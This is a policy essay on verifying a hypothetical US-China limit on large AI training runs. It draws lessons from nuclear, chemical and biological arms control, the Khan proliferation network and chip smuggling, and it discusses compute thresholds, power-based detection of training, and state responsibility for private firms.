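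A technology can move from one category to another. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, largely because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and sites to launch satellites and warheads. The United States wanted inspectors at both military and space launch sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Satellites moved in the opposite direction. Once a spacecraft could dock with a satellite either to repair it or to wreck it, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed, and the Soviet Union repeatedly asked for a ban to include the civilian Space Shuttle.

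Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies and expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They suggest controlling behaviour instead of capabilities, although states could then respond only after the damage was done. The evidence for the theory is suggestive but thin at the extremes. Only two technologies fall in the easiest category and five in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe classified them all themselves. Their study also leaves out components such as microprocessors, which a compute agreement would count. Their prediction about AI concerns finished military systems, whose purpose depends on code that no state wants to show.

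Daley places large training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. Outsiders can find the building, as they could a silo, and estimate its power use. But the same chips may serve a laboratory's research, its paying customers and an intelligence agency, so finding out what they are doing exposes much more than the training run being inspected. The missile case suggests that governments could reduce this problem by agreeing to carry out their largest training runs only at designated sites, away from military work. An undeclared run elsewhere would then be easier to recognize as a violation.

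### What a compute limit measures

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) contrasts AI chips with sarin. Sarin has no civilian use, so a chemical inspector can check whether it is present. The same cluster of AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an AI inspector might have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. The reference agreement avoids that judgement because a violation depends only on whether the state declared a large run and allowed monitoring, whatever the model is for.

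Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives two reasons besides visibility why regulators favour compute. Governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and they can express a limit as a number of operations. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and places extra duties on its developer. However, the regulators rely on figures that developers report and cannot independently check them.

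Even a numerical limit requires a definition of what to count, because clusters do other work besides training. Software that examines power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but Ansari notes that the operators were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing. Meters built into the chips could count operations directly, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to become widespread enough.

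Better algorithms are a deeper problem because they change what a given number of operations can achieve. Suppose the two governments set the limit at 10²⁶ operations, slightly below the 1.2 × 10²⁶ needed for the one-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. Suppose also that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. This rate is an assumption, since the real one is uncertain and probably varies between tasks. After *t* years, a model of the same ability would need

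1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2ᵗ operations.

If the computation needed to train the model halved every year, it would fall below the limit after about three months. After three years, training would take 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 15 per cent of the limit, and a developer could do it on 5,000 chips in the same time it once took on 40,000. If the halving took two years, the computation needed would still fall below the limit after about six months.

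Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If this continued for three years, the largest training run would grow 64-fold, from 1.2 × 10²⁶ to about 7.7 × 10²⁷ operations.

The parties would then want to raise or lower the limit, depending on what they want it to catch. To cover every model as capable as the original one, they would have to cut the limit to about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, and would receive declarations of many routine commercial runs. To cover only the leading runs, they would have to raise it to 6.4 × 10²⁷. A run just below that level would achieve what would have taken 5.1 × 10²⁸ operations at the start, or 512 times the original limit. The higher limit suits an agreement meant to warn each side of the other's most advanced work, while an agreement meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of circulation would need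 the lower one. The parties can therefore define a violation without referring to purpose, but they still have to agree on what the limit is for.

Developers can also improve a model after the main training run by training it further on specialized material, giving it software tools or letting it work longer on each problem. Daley notes that extra computation at the time of use can add new abilities without a new training run. A state could therefore make every required declaration and still surprise the other side with what its models can do.

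Developers could also stay under the limit of 10²⁶ operations by splitting up the work. One developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, save it, and continue the next month under another name. Two companies could each carry out half of a run in different countries. To cover both cases, the treaty would have to count all the computation that went into a model, including earlier versions and work at other sites. It would also need a rule for distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, because the second model benefits from computation that its own developer never carried out.

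Running finished models, known as inference, can use as much computation as training them. By a common rule of thumb, generating one word fragment takes about two operations per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would perform 10²⁶ operations to produce 50 trillion fragments for its users. Ordinary commercial services would exceed the treaty's limit if it counted all computation, but excluding inference would let a state describe a training run as customer service, as China does in the earlier example of the undeclared run. Training and inference are also hard to separate in practice, because much recent training consists of having a model generate answers and rewarding the good ones.

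Careful drafting can deal with some of this, but the text will quickly become outdated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, while AI abilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. In a two-party agreement, every revision needs both governments' consent, so whichever benefits from an outdated limit can keep it by refusing to negotiate. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start on a formula for adjusting the limit, or by having it expire unless both renew it. Automatic expiry would put pressure on both sides but could also end the agreement by accident.

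### Lewis's objections

Lewis doubts that governments will get as far as drafting such a text. He is writing about a proposed agreement against using AI to make biological weapons, but most of his conditions for an agreement would apply to any AI treaty. The leading states must see the same threat, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and must agree that it needs a joint response. In his view, China seems to think it can manage the risks without pausing development. He also wants few parties in the negotiations, because each additional one makes agreement harder.

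Lewis thinks that the dual-use problem makes biological controls either too loose or needlessly restrictive, and that outsiders can't verify much from a distance without consent. His example is the pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the United States bombed in 1998, after satellite images and a soil sample seemed to connect it with weapons. Lewis describes the suspected weapons as biological. American officials spoke at the time of a nerve gas ingredient, but the mistaken bombing supports his point in either case.

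Large data centres are easier to find and count than fermenters. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI development and use in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would install single-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and use a jointly checked facility to analyse the records without revealing private data. The prospects for verifying rules on AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, are much worse.

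This answers the comparison with breweries well, as long as the agreement covers only very large training runs. It helps less with the agreement Lewis discusses, because a specialized model for designing viruses may need far less computation than a general one and would not stand out among thousands of lawful projects.

It also doesn't meet his political objections. Battleships were as easy to count as data centres are, but R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that the naval limits of the 1920s still ended up favouring Japan, which abandoned them after the other powers had planned their fleets around them. Lewis adds that in talks on conventional weapons, China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Either government could do the same with a compute limit. If American laboratories were training the largest models, a limit set just above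 China's biggest runs would require the United States to declare its most advanced work without requiring China to declare anything.

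## Proving a violation with incomplete or secret evidence

Once the parties have agreed on what counts as a violation, somebody has to show that one occurred. The accuser may have only a weak signal that an innocent event could also have produced. It may have strong evidence but be unable to share it without revealing how it got it. Or other governments may not believe the accuser, whatever it shows them. Better sensors help with weak signals but do much less about secrecy or distrust.

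### Seven inspections or three

In 1963, Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check whether unexplained tremors were secret tests, and Moscow offered three. In a message to Khrushchev, President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, pointed out that the West had already cut its demand from about twenty inspections to seven, and said the remaining gap "should not be impossible to resolve", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*.

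The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that even Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported the official view that the Soviet Union could hide underground tests smaller than five kilotons, but added that advances in seismology had made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted.

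Washington could have gained more from better seismology than from four extra inspections, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 50 tremors a year remain unidentified, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognize a test when they reach one. Three inspections would have a 28 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 55 per cent chance. If better instruments cut the unidentified tremors to 20, with all five tests still among them, three inspections would have a 60 per cent chance.

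That leaves open how high the chance needs to be, a question seismologists could not answer. Opponents of a ban also pointed out that a cheat could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but its effectiveness depended on the geology, the digging and the other traces it would leave. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, says opponents assumed conditions that favoured the cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the trick and the consequences of being caught. An international group of scientists later spent two decades developing methods that went into the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 anyway, and its opponents were still arguing that small tests could escape detection.

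### Yellow rain

In a speech in Berlin on 13 September 1981, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in South-East Asia with mycotoxins, which are poisons made by fungi (Tucker 2001, *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*). Refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow rain that made people ill, and an American laboratory had reported toxins in a few samples. The Congressional Research Service's *Yellow Rain and Related Issues* explains that the United States had to prove both that somebody had used such weapons and that the Soviet Union was involved.

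The United States never convincingly proved that the toxins had been used. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who later mapped the Sverdlovsk deaths, and his colleagues found that the yellow spots were largely digested pollen and concluded that they were the droppings of wild honeybees, which swarm out of their nests and defecate in flight. Government laboratories in the United States and Britain tested many more samples without confirming the toxins. Bee droppings explain the spots but not every illness the refugees reported, and some analysts still think that an attack of some kind took place.

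Washington didn't withdraw the charge. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) traces it from the president's first report to Congress on Soviet noncompliance, in 1984, through later reports up to 1987. According to Roberts, the episode led many American allies to conclude that the United States could not be trusted to keep its evidence straight. In the 1990s the Clinton administration failed to persuade other governments that Iran had secret weapons programmes. The loss of trust mattered because some American accusations were right. During the yellow rain years, Washington also accused Moscow over the anthrax at Sverdlovsk, which had come from a military laboratory.

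Roberts's suspicion that allies dispute evidence to avoid acting on it also fits this history. An ally that doesn't want to bear the cost of sanctions can cite the accuser's past mistakes, and an ally with honest doubts will say much the same. Asking each government beforehand what evidence would satisfy it would help distinguish the two.

### Secret sources and the case against Iraq

In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments said that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of their case depended on sources they could not reveal. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The main source was an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence was protecting. American officers had almost no access to him, and the Council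 had none. He later admitted making the story up.

Another claim was discredited before the war because outsiders could check it. Washington alleged that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, and in February it gave the IAEA the documents behind the claim. On 7 March the agency's head told the Council that they were not authentic. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Afterwards an American-led search team, the Iraq Survey Group, found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

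Governments that had doubted the claims were therefore right, whatever their motives, and later accusers found it harder to win support. In August 2013 the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked Parliament to back military action over a chemical attack in Syria, and acknowledged that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. Parliament voted against it by 285 to 272. UN inspectors confirmed soon afterwards that somebody had used sarin. Memories of Iraq contributed to the defeat, but many members also feared being drawn into another war.

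A government that learns of a violation through an agent or an intercepted message may want to expose it, but doing so tells the violator how to hide better. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, it did not publicly identify the missile. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, argues that an international body can help if it receives intelligence, checks it and acts on it without passing it around. Carnegie and Carson found that governments shared more intelligence with the IAEA once the agency had become better at protecting it, and that there were then fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Other things also changed in those years, including the end of the Cold War, so the agency's improvements may not fully explain the decline. The paper also warns that this arrangement gives influence to the states that have intelligence,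 because they choose what to share.

This solution would be hard to use under the US-China reference agreement. China would jointly run the secretariat, so any intelligence the US shared with it about a hidden Chinese cluster would reach the Chinese government. The two states could appoint a small panel from third countries to receive such intelligence in confidence, but they would have to trust its members with their secrets.

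### Access that exposes the inspected state

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is that the access needed to verify an agreement can endanger the inspected state. A state accepts limits only if it can see enough of its rival's forces to know that the rival is complying, but the same access may reveal where those forces are weak and how to attack them. An agreement is possible only if the least access that would reveal a violation in time is no more than the inspected state can allow without endangering itself. Satellites could count missile silos from space, so verifying limits on silos required almost no access. Coe and Vaynman count Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War among the cases in which no acceptable level of access existed, since inspections could also help an enemy choose its targets.

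Inspecting a large computing cluster could carry a similar risk. Daley notes that inspectors could learn how fast a state can mobilize its chips, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites serve its intelligence agencies. A rival planning sabotage would want to know all of this.

### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. As an example with invented figures, suppose the reference agreement covers 200 data centres, and four of them (2 per cent) contain a hidden training run. The monitoring raises an alarm at 90 per cent of violating sites and 5 per cent of compliant ones.

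| | Violating sites | Honest sites | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | 4 | 196 | |
| Alarm on the first check | 3.6 | 9.8 | 27% |
| Alarm again on an independent second check | 3.24 | 0.49 | 87% |

About 27 per cent of the first alarms are real, because compliant sites outnumber violating ones by 49 to 1. If Washington announced every alarm as a Chinese violation, it would be wrong nearly three times in four, and would soon have as little credibility as it had after yellow rain. A second check with the same error rates, carried out only where the first raised an alarm, increases the share of real alarms to 87 per cent. But requiring two alarms misses 19 per cent of violators, compared with 10 per cent for a single check.

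The second check has to be independent, so that whatever causes an error in the first does not also cause one in the second. If both rely on power use, a compliant site running an unusual scientific simulation may trigger both. If the second check cleared only half of the false alarms, 4.9 would remain, and just 40 per cent of the alarms raised by both checks would be real. Using a power meter and then inspecting the chips would be better than using two power meters.

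Governments can also disagree honestly about whether an alarm is real, even when they accept the same error rates. An American official who believes that 10 per cent of Chinese sites are cheating should put the chance that a first alarm is real at 67 per cent, while an outsider who believes 2 per cent are cheating should put it at 27 per cent. A second independent alarm would narrow the gap, raising their estimates to 97 and 87 per cent.

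### What AI hardware can prove

Chips could keep a record of their own work. The firmware (the built-in software that runs a chip) would save snapshots of a model during training and store a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors would later compare the hashes from a sample of chips with the training runs the owner had declared. If a hidden run used 5 per cent of a site's chips, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Sampling would not detect runs on chips the state had never declared.

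Such records need to be tamper-evident, meaning that altering them leaves traces. Ansari considers this a more realistic standard than making chips tamper-proof. A well-equipped state could open and modify individual chips, but doing so to thousands would be implausibly expensive. A back door added during design or manufacturing is a greater danger because it would affect every chip in a production run. Some AI chips already count their operations, but manufacturers designed those counters for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware.

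Cryptography could let an owner prove what its chips did without handing over the logs. In one method, the developer commits to the saved snapshots, and a verifier repeats short stretches of the training to check whether each snapshot leads to the next. In April 2026, Ansari rated this method as still needing research. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that a claim is true, would protect the model as well, but it takes too much computation for large training runs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to prove, with less computation, that a particular finished model produced an answer correctly, but this proof reveals information about the model, which its owner would want to hide.

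Neither government is likely to trust a monitoring chip that the other designed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world. *If you can't trust, then verify*, an explainer published in August 2026, describes Naci Cankaya's proposal for a passive optical device that gives each side a copy of the traffic. The verifier sends home only fingerprints of the traffic, then picks some outputs to check. Computers in a sealed room at the site repeat the calculations that produced those outputs, and only a signed verdict leaves the room.

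If *n* random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that less than 3/*n* of the traffic breaks the rules, so 300 clean checks put the limit at 1 per cent. The design still needs much engineering. It also suits finished models better than training, which has no neat series of questions and answers to repeat and can go on for weeks inside a building with little traffic leaving it.

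Sensors outside the chips avoid some of these problems, and researchers have begun to test them against operators who disguise their work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a system that used a current probe on the power supply of a single AI chip. The system learned the electrical pattern of permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

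At that rate, 40,000 chips would produce about 4,500 false alarms an hour, far too many if every chip's alarm counted as an accusation. But the rate is based on a single false alarm, which is too little to estimate it from, and a verifier could wait until many chips raised alarms together, as they would during a large run. A worse problem is that an operator can corrupt the recording of permitted work that the system learns from. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to a recording of less than half an hour, the system completely stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. To prevent this, the verifier would have to control what the chips were doing while it made the recording.

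A meter on a whole building would be easier to install. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so power use rises and falls rhythmically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. The program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Of eight disguises tested, only drastically varying the amount of computation from step to step worked, and even then the program caught at least 87 per cent of runs over a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small-scale tests, this disguise forced the developer to use roughly two to four times as much computation to get the same result.

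With those last two rates, about 95 per cent of one day's alarms in the 200-site example would be real. But a secretariat that repeated the test every day would get about 70 false alarms a year, so it would need to follow up every alarm. The rates also come from simulated data centres, and real ones may be messier. Kimpson and colleagues note that other work with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm.

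Inspectors would follow up an alarm through managed access, for which the Chemical Weapons Convention already has detailed rules. Under those rules, a host may cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to testing for listed chemicals, while inspectors may choose rooms at random. At a data centre, the host could hide the racks that serve its intelligence agencies and let inspectors choose chips from the rest. Ansari classes physical inspection as usable today, unlike most of the chip-based methods. Inspectors can't be everywhere all the time, so physical inspection works better as the second check than as the first.

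### How much certainty to ask for

Daley worries that closer monitoring exposes secrets even when the data look harmless. A rival might learn from a series of bare compliance reports how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, especially by combining the reports with satellite images and hiring records. The rival can also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. The inspected state fears this and shares less, which leaves more doubt, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand closer monitoring. Daley proposes letting the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Recent work has measured and reduced such leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that these results would hold against a hostile government.

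The loop depends partly on how much certainty each side demands. *Trust, but P(verify)*, a 2026 essay by Panda with James McKeon, advises AI negotiators to avoid worst-case thinking. Governments find this harder the more harm a technology could do. American planners, for example, could never set aside the possibility of a Soviet first strike. The essay attributes the difficulties of nuclear verification mainly to politics, although technology has also limited what can be verified. A government that insists on ruling out every hidden run will never be satisfied, because it can always imagine one that is smaller or better hidden.

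The two governments could instead decide beforehand how large an undeclared run the system must catch, how quickly and with what probability. They might settle for a 90 per cent chance of finding a run of 10²⁶ operations within a month, and accept that smaller runs will sometimes go undetected. That would be reasonable for an agreement meant to give warning, but much riskier for one meant to keep a single dangerous model from being built. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends starting with an incomplete system that has the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

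## Holding states responsible for private firms and commercial networks

Inspectors may prove that a hidden training run took place and still not know which government, if any, is responsible for it. Treaties bind states, but a private company may own the data centre, another may rent it, and the host government may deny knowing about either. Attribution, which means connecting the act to a state, depends on who did what and on legal rules about whose acts count as the state's.

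### Whose acts count as the state's

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out these rules in 59 articles. Courts treat many of them as binding custom, although they are not a treaty. A state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches an obligation it had at the time. The conduct of a state's own organs, including ministries, courts, local governments and state laboratories, is always attributable to it. This holds even when an official disobeys orders, provided the official was acting in an official capacity.

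A state normally isn't responsible for a private company's conduct, but there are three main exceptions. The first applies when the law has given the company governmental powers and the company was using them at the time. If a private railway has been given police powers, for example, the state is responsible for the arrests it makes but not for its ticket sales. The second applies when the company acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The third applies when the government adopts the conduct as its own afterwards. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the occupation became an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities had approved it and decided to continue it.

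Control is hard to prove. In 1986 the same court found that the United States had financed and supplied the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for all their crimes because that would have required effective control of the particular operations. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test, "overall control", but it was deciding whether a war was international, not whether a state was responsible. Owning a company does not make a state responsible for the company's actions unless the state used its ownership to bring them about. China would therefore not automatically be responsible if a state-owned cloud provider hid a training run.

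Where no exception applies, the state is responsible only for its own failure to prevent the harm. The rule goes back to a case in which fumes from a Canadian company's smelter damaged farms in Washington State. In 1941 a tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury of this kind in another. The state must exercise due diligence, which means making a reasonable effort to prevent the harm, not guaranteeing a result.

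The International Court of Justice described this duty at length in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. A government needs laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and must apply them vigilantly. The court expects more of a state as the possible harm becomes more likely or more serious, as scientific knowledge improves, and as the state's resources grow. It rejected some governments' argument that they could not be responsible for emissions by private companies. It said that a failure to regulate is the state's own wrongful act, so nobody has to attribute the company's conduct to the state. A state can be responsible even if no damage follows, but a victim seeking compensation has to show that the failure caused its loss. The opinion is not binding, and because it concerns the environment, it applies to AI only by analogy.

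States can dispute what "reasonable effort" requires, so some treaties specify it. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, and to make such acts crimes. Each member must also apply this criminal law to its citizens abroad and set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW. Before anything goes wrong, other parties can check whether a state has passed such a law. Under the Commission's articles, by contrast, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs.

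### What the Khan network sold

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a supplier to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, where he ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for the country's bomb, using parts he bought in Europe. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI, 2007) reports that two Dutch companies delivered 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes. The Dutch government had asked them not to but had no export ban to invoke. A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983. The case collapsed two years later because he had never properly received the summons.

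By then Khan had the suppliers and expertise to sell centrifuges as well as buy them. According to openDemocracy, Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs in a Dubai hotel room in 1987. Iran struggled to build the machines and came back in 1993 for finished ones. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, told Malaysian police that he had shipped two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran in 1994 or 1995. According to Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, carried in two briefcases. These deals became the foundation of Iran's enrichment programme at Natanz. Khan also supplied North Korea.

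Libya wanted a complete industry, and RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* describes its order for a plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which required about a million parts. The network also supplied uranium gas and a design for a nuclear weapon. Tahir named middlemen from Germany, Turkey, Britain and Switzerland. Machines for a Libyan workshop came from Spain and Italy, and Libyan technicians went to Spain to learn to use them. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that police in South Africa found trunks full of designs from Khan's laboratory and a videotape of its inner workings, and arrested four people.

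The centrifuge parts came from a Malaysian factory with about 30 staff. The newspaper Dawn reported that the prime minister's son owned it. Between December 2002 and August 2003 the factory sent four shipments to Dubai, under an order worth 13 million ringgit, or about $3.4 million. The managers said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. A Swiss consultant took back the drawings after each job, telling staff that he was protecting trade secrets. Export controls did not cover the aluminium. Malaysia's nuclear licensing officials looked at photographs of the parts and said the parts "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components".

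On 4 October 2003 American and Italian authorities removed five containers of these parts from a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, at the Italian port of Taranto. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December. Tahir said that the authorities missed a Turkish supplier's goods, which reached Libya on the same ship, and that he sent another consignment from Dubai two weeks after the seizure.

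### Pakistan's claim of ignorance

Pakistan hesitated to arrest Khan, a national hero. Secretary of State Powell then told President Pervez Musharraf that Washington was about to make the affair public. In February 2004 Khan confessed to supplying Libya, North Korea and Iran, and within a day the government gave him a conditional pardon and put him under house arrest. It presented him as a greedy man who had deceived the state. Musharraf later said he had long suspected Khan, but that the United States had given him no evidence until the autumn of 2003.

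FFI finds it implausible that the Pakistani authorities knew nothing about Khan's dealings. The army guarded his laboratory, and he could use cargo planes and avoid customs inspections. General Mirza Aslam Beg, the army chief from 1988 to 1991, admitted that Khan had told him about a transfer of used centrifuges, though Beg said he had also heard that they were outdated. A former American ambassador recalled Beg describing an understanding that Pakistan would give Iran nuclear help in return for oil and conventional weapons. Khan and the politicians gave conflicting accounts of who had approved what.

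Pakistan's account was hard to disprove because Pakistan would not let the IAEA or the United States interview Khan, the main witness. The IAEA could submit written questions, and Pakistani officials sent back what they said were his answers. Officials questioned between 11 and 25 laboratory employees and prosecuted none of them. The government had turned the matter into a criminal case by blaming Khan alone, and the pardon ended that case.

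Ignorance was a weaker legal defence for Pakistan than it appeared. Khan ran a state laboratory and sold some of the laboratory's own equipment, so a court could have attributed at least those sales to Pakistan even if he had exceeded his authority. It was harder to find an obligation that Pakistan had broken, because it had never joined the NPT. Under the Commission's articles, a state that knowingly helps another to commit a wrongful act is responsible only if the act would also have been wrongful had the helper committed it. Pakistan, unlike Iran and Libya, had never promised not to seek nuclear weapons.

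The political response was also mild, because Washington wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. It had tolerated Pakistan's own nuclear programme in the 1980s for similar reasons. In January 2009 the United States imposed sanctions on 13 people and three companies, but not on the Pakistani state. A Pakistani court ended Khan's house arrest the following month, and he died in 2021 without standing trial.

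His partners received little more punishment than he did. FFI lists arrests and prosecutions in eight countries, with little cooperation between them. A South African court gave a German engineer an 18-year sentence in 2007 and suspended all of it. Three members of a Swiss family of engineers pleaded guilty in 2012 and served no more time than they had already spent in custody. Prosecutors everywhere had to show that a supplier knew what ordinary-looking parts were for.

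### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council responded to Khan's confession in less than three months with *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004). The resolution ordered all states to pass and enforce laws forbidding non-state actors to make, acquire or transfer nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure related materials and control exports and transshipment, with penalties for violators. The resolution binds countries that never signed the weapons treaties, including Pakistan, which then had a seat on the Council and voted in favour.

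Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor covers anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", including an official who sells secrets without permission. This closed the legal gap that the Khan case had exposed, but the Security Council did not challenge Pakistan's claim that Khan had acted without authorization. It treated the affair as a failure to control individuals and named no government.

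By November 2025, 185 states had reported on their measures and eight had not, according to the 1540 Committee, the Security Council body that oversees the resolution. A report lists what a state has done or plans to do, but does not prove that customs officers open containers. The committee also has limited means of checking. *Non-Proliferation* (Security Council Report, 2026) reports that six of its nine expert posts were filled in March 2026. The United States wanted the committee to supervise the experts less closely, while Russia wanted to keep them under strict direction. A full review is due by December 2027.

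### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

The chemical industry shows that private companies can tolerate intrusive rules. Companies that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts declare them to their government, which passes the declarations to the OPCW. OPCW inspectors then visit some of the plants. Before the pandemic, they carried out about 240 industry inspections a year among roughly 5,000 plants, or about one per plant every 20 years.

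Industry representatives had helped negotiators work out these procedures during the 1980s, and companies tested them in trial inspections. Companies cooperated partly because Iraq had made poison gas with materials and equipment from Western suppliers, which embarrassed the whole industry. A ban also cost them little because weapons chemicals were a tiny part of their business, and managed access protected their formulas. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. American manufacturers estimated that they could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the Senate refused to ratify, and they lobbied for ratification.

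Even so, the United States was late. The convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress passed the law applying it to companies only in October 1998, and American companies did not file their declarations until 2000. The United States was therefore in breach for about three years, although no company had done anything wrong.

American drug companies opposed routine visits under the proposed biological weapons protocol. Their most valuable secrets were in the organisms and processes that inspectors would examine, and they faced no comparable loss of trade if the protocol failed. AI developers would have similar concerns about secrecy, because large training runs are central to their business. But negotiators could give them a commercial reason to accept monitoring by allowing only companies that do so to buy advanced chips or sell computing services across borders.

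### AI developers and their governments

Khan's suppliers were small workshops and traders. ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in 2006 that the agency had found 30 companies in 30 countries. By contrast, only a handful of developers can carry out the largest AI training runs, and most are American or Chinese. They have known executives, bank accounts and buildings, so courts and regulators can reach them. A government with such developers in its territory would find it hard to claim that it lacked the means to control them, and by the International Court's reasoning it would owe more diligence than a poor country with weak customs controls.

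But governments also depend on these companies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An official who relies on a company's models has a reason to accept its explanation of a suspicious training run. A contract can also change who is responsible, because if a ministry instructs a company to train a model in secret, the run is the state's own act.

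There are doubts about Chinese regulators because they answer to the Communist Party and because local officials gain from investment and from having a famous AI company in their city. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories. This changed only when Beijing sent inspectors who bypassed local officials. China's nuclear regulators also belong to party-led ministries, but they work alongside IAEA inspectors, which suggests that technical competence and outside checks can partly make up for a lack of independence.

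Interference by local officials makes concealment more likely, but it also makes the concealment easier to attribute to the state. A city government is an organ of the state, so if its officials helped to hide a cluster, China would be responsible for their conduct even if they had defied Beijing. If an American company deceived its regulator without official help, the United States would be responsible only for poor supervision.

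American regulators are not reliably independent either. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. In 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed to withstand political pressure. An AI regulator would need engineers who understand frontier training, and most of them work for the companies it would supervise. China would therefore have good reason to ask for more than an American regulator's assurances.

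### Smuggled chips

The reference agreement covers declared chips, so a stock of undeclared ones would weaken it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a smuggling trade has developed in response. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If these matched the chips in the earlier example, 140,000 would be three and a half times as many as one training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations needs. But smugglers sell to many buyers, so somebody would have to gather the chips in one place.

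Court cases over chip smuggling describe methods similar to those of Khan's middlemen. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips using false shipping papers. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers worth about $390 million, which the government said had gone on to Malaysia.

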